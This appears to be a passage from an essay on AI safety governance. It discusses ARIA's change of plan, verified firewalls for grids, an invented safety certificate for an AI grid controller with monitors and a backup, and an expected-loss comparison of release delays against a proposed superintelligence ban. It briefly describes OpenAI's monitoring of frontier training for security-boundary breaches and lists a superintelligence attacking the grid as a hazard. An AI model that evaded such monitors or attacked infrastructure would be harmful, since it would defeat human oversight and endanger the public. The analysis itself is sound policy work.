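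Ammann gives two reasons for the change of plan. AI progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The programme's leaders also came to think that timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, so they turned to making society more resilient.

The £18 million was for teams that would have trained AI systems to use the programme's tools. In an interview with ARIA in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial development would probably soon supply many of the abilities he needed, so ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop, and ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

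An organisation can adopt defences without waiting for others. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems now send many signals over the internet that once had their own wires, which gives attackers a way in. A grid operator that installed such a firewall would be safer even if no government signed a treaty and no AI company submitted a safety case. Certificates need more cooperation because, as Ammann writes, a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it".

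Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in computer security, AI systems may be able to attack before defenders have strengthened all the important targets. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but they don't justify delaying the firewall. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important uses to come afterwards, so these defences will also take time.

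### A certificate for the grid controller

The regulator of the imaginary regional grid could issue the certificate below. The controller now has a monitor and a backup controller. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Controller version 4, with its monitor and backup, keeps voltage and frequency within limits in every situation that world model version 9 allows. These include the loss of any one line or generator while any number of home solar inverters disconnect. The regulator puts the chance that the model contains a serious mistake at up to 5%. |
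| Operating limits | One district with a tenth of the region's demand. Enough power in reserve to replace all home solar output at any moment. Air temperature between −5°C and 32°C. Outside these limits, the backup takes over. |
| Labour-limited checks done | A proof checker accepted the proof. Engineers compared the model with the register of lines and found evidence for every assumption the proof needs. They tested 200 installed inverters, and 58 disconnected during a brief voltage drop. The developer corrected the model and produced a new proof. |
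| Time-limited checks outstanding | The district's response to a real voltage drop. A full summer and winter. Wear on switches and transformers, with inspections every six months. |
| Independence of the checkers | The regulator chose the engineers, and the developer paid for them through a common fund. Three AI systems also read the model. The regulator gives them little more weight than one, because they probably share many errors. |
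| Expiry | Twelve months after issue, or as soon as anyone changes the controller, monitor, backup or model. The old control system then takes over, and the operator must keep it staffed until the regulator says otherwise. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An outage that the model did not predict. An alarm that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes. A missed inspection. Evidence that the developer withheld a relevant test result. |

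The 5% in the claim reflects the possibility that the real grid might differ from the model. The inverter test took a few days and found the mistake that the proof and the simulations had missed. The developer could then have set a fixed proportion of disconnections in the model, but allowing any number also covers a street where every house has the same faulty setting.

The regulator adapted the 30-minute rule from AI development. When monitors at OpenAI report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are otherwise expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A blackout may spread in seconds, so the grid's backup could take over at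 once while staff investigate.

The last ground for withdrawing a certificate, that the developer hid a bad result, comes from the 737 MAX. The risk of losing the certificate gives developers a stronger reason to report bad results, but only if someone can eventually find out about the hidden ones.

### Which hazards each proposal catches

The proposed ban would hardly affect the controller. Scher and colleagues exempt safe AI with a specific purpose, such as self-driving cars, and a grid controller would probably qualify. Engineers could still use existing AI models to write and check world models, but they would get no better general models while the ban lasted. The first column of the table therefore shows what would happen if the regulator applied the same rule to the controller and waited for engineers to agree that it was safe.

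During either kind of wait, the operator can run the controller in shadow mode, where it reads live measurements and records what it would do but cannot act.

| Hazard | Wait for consensus | Wait 90 days | Certificate | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home solar inverters disconnect | Probably found | Found if a voltage drop occurs or someone tests the inverters | Found by the inverter test | Reserve power limits the outage |
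| The model omits data centres that switch to their own generators | Probably found | Found if a voltage drop occurs | Missed at first, but the harm should stay in one district | Spare capacity and hospital generators limit the harm |
| Frequent switching wears out transformers | Missed, because the controller never operates | Missed | Inspections may find it | Spare transformers shorten the outage |
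| A hacker sends false commands | Depends on the testers | Depends on the testers | Missed unless the checks cover security | A verified firewall may stop the attack |
| A superintelligence attacks the grid | Not addressed by checks on the controller; the ban itself aims to prevent this | Not addressed; waits for frontier models might delay it by months | Not addressed | Probably too weak |

Shadow mode cannot reveal the transformer problem because the controller's decisions have no effect on the equipment. Some evidence will appear only when the controller is operating equipment, however long the engineers wait. The certificate lets them gather that evidence while exposing a tenth of the region to the risk.

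### What delay costs

Suppose the controller would save the region £20 million a year in fuel, and a region-wide blackout would cost £500 million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model contains a mistake, like the missing data centres, that the first large voltage drop will expose. If the operator releases the controller everywhere at once, the expected loss is £25 million (5% of £500 million).

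If large voltage drops happen at random about twice a year, the chance of at least one during a wait of t years is

1 − e⁻²ᵗ

That is about 5% for ten days, 39% for 90 days and 78% for nine months. In the table, the operator always recognises the mistake in the shadow-mode records and corrects it before release. A blackout confined to the district costs a tenth as much as a regional one.

| Decision | Expected blackout loss avoided | Fuel savings given up | Net benefit |
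|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 10 days | £1.3 million | £0.5 million | £0.8 million |
| Wait 90 days | £9.7 million | £4.9 million | £4.8 million |
| Wait nine months | £19.4 million | £15 million | £4.4 million |
| Wait for the first large voltage drop, six months on average | £25 million | £10 million | £15 million |
| Use the controller in one district until the first large voltage drop, then everywhere | £22.5 million | £9 million | £13.5 million |
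| Wait ten years for consensus | £25 million | £200 million | −£175 million |

Waiting for a particular event works much better here than waiting for a fixed time, because a fixed wait may end before the event or continue long after it. annawang also mentions waits that end when a condition is met. But nobody knows how long such a wait will last, and there is about a 14% chance of no large voltage drop in the first year. The limited certificate does nearly as well, and the table does not count its value in finding problems like transformer wear. The table also leaves out the cost of the reserve power, and the certificate would do worse if a failure could spread beyond the district.

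These results depend heavily on the 5% chance of a serious mistake. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss from immediate release is £5 million, and every delay in the table costs more than it saves. Waiting for the first voltage drop and starting with one district both break even at 2%. Competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the real figure is 1% or 5%, and therefore about whether to release or delay.

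Much of the disagreement about superintelligence has the same form. If the possible loss is human extinction rather than a blackout, even a small probability can justify giving up years of benefits, which is why Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable. An opponent of the ban could argue that the probability is far lower, that a ban would not reduce it, or that the lives AI might save in those years matter more.
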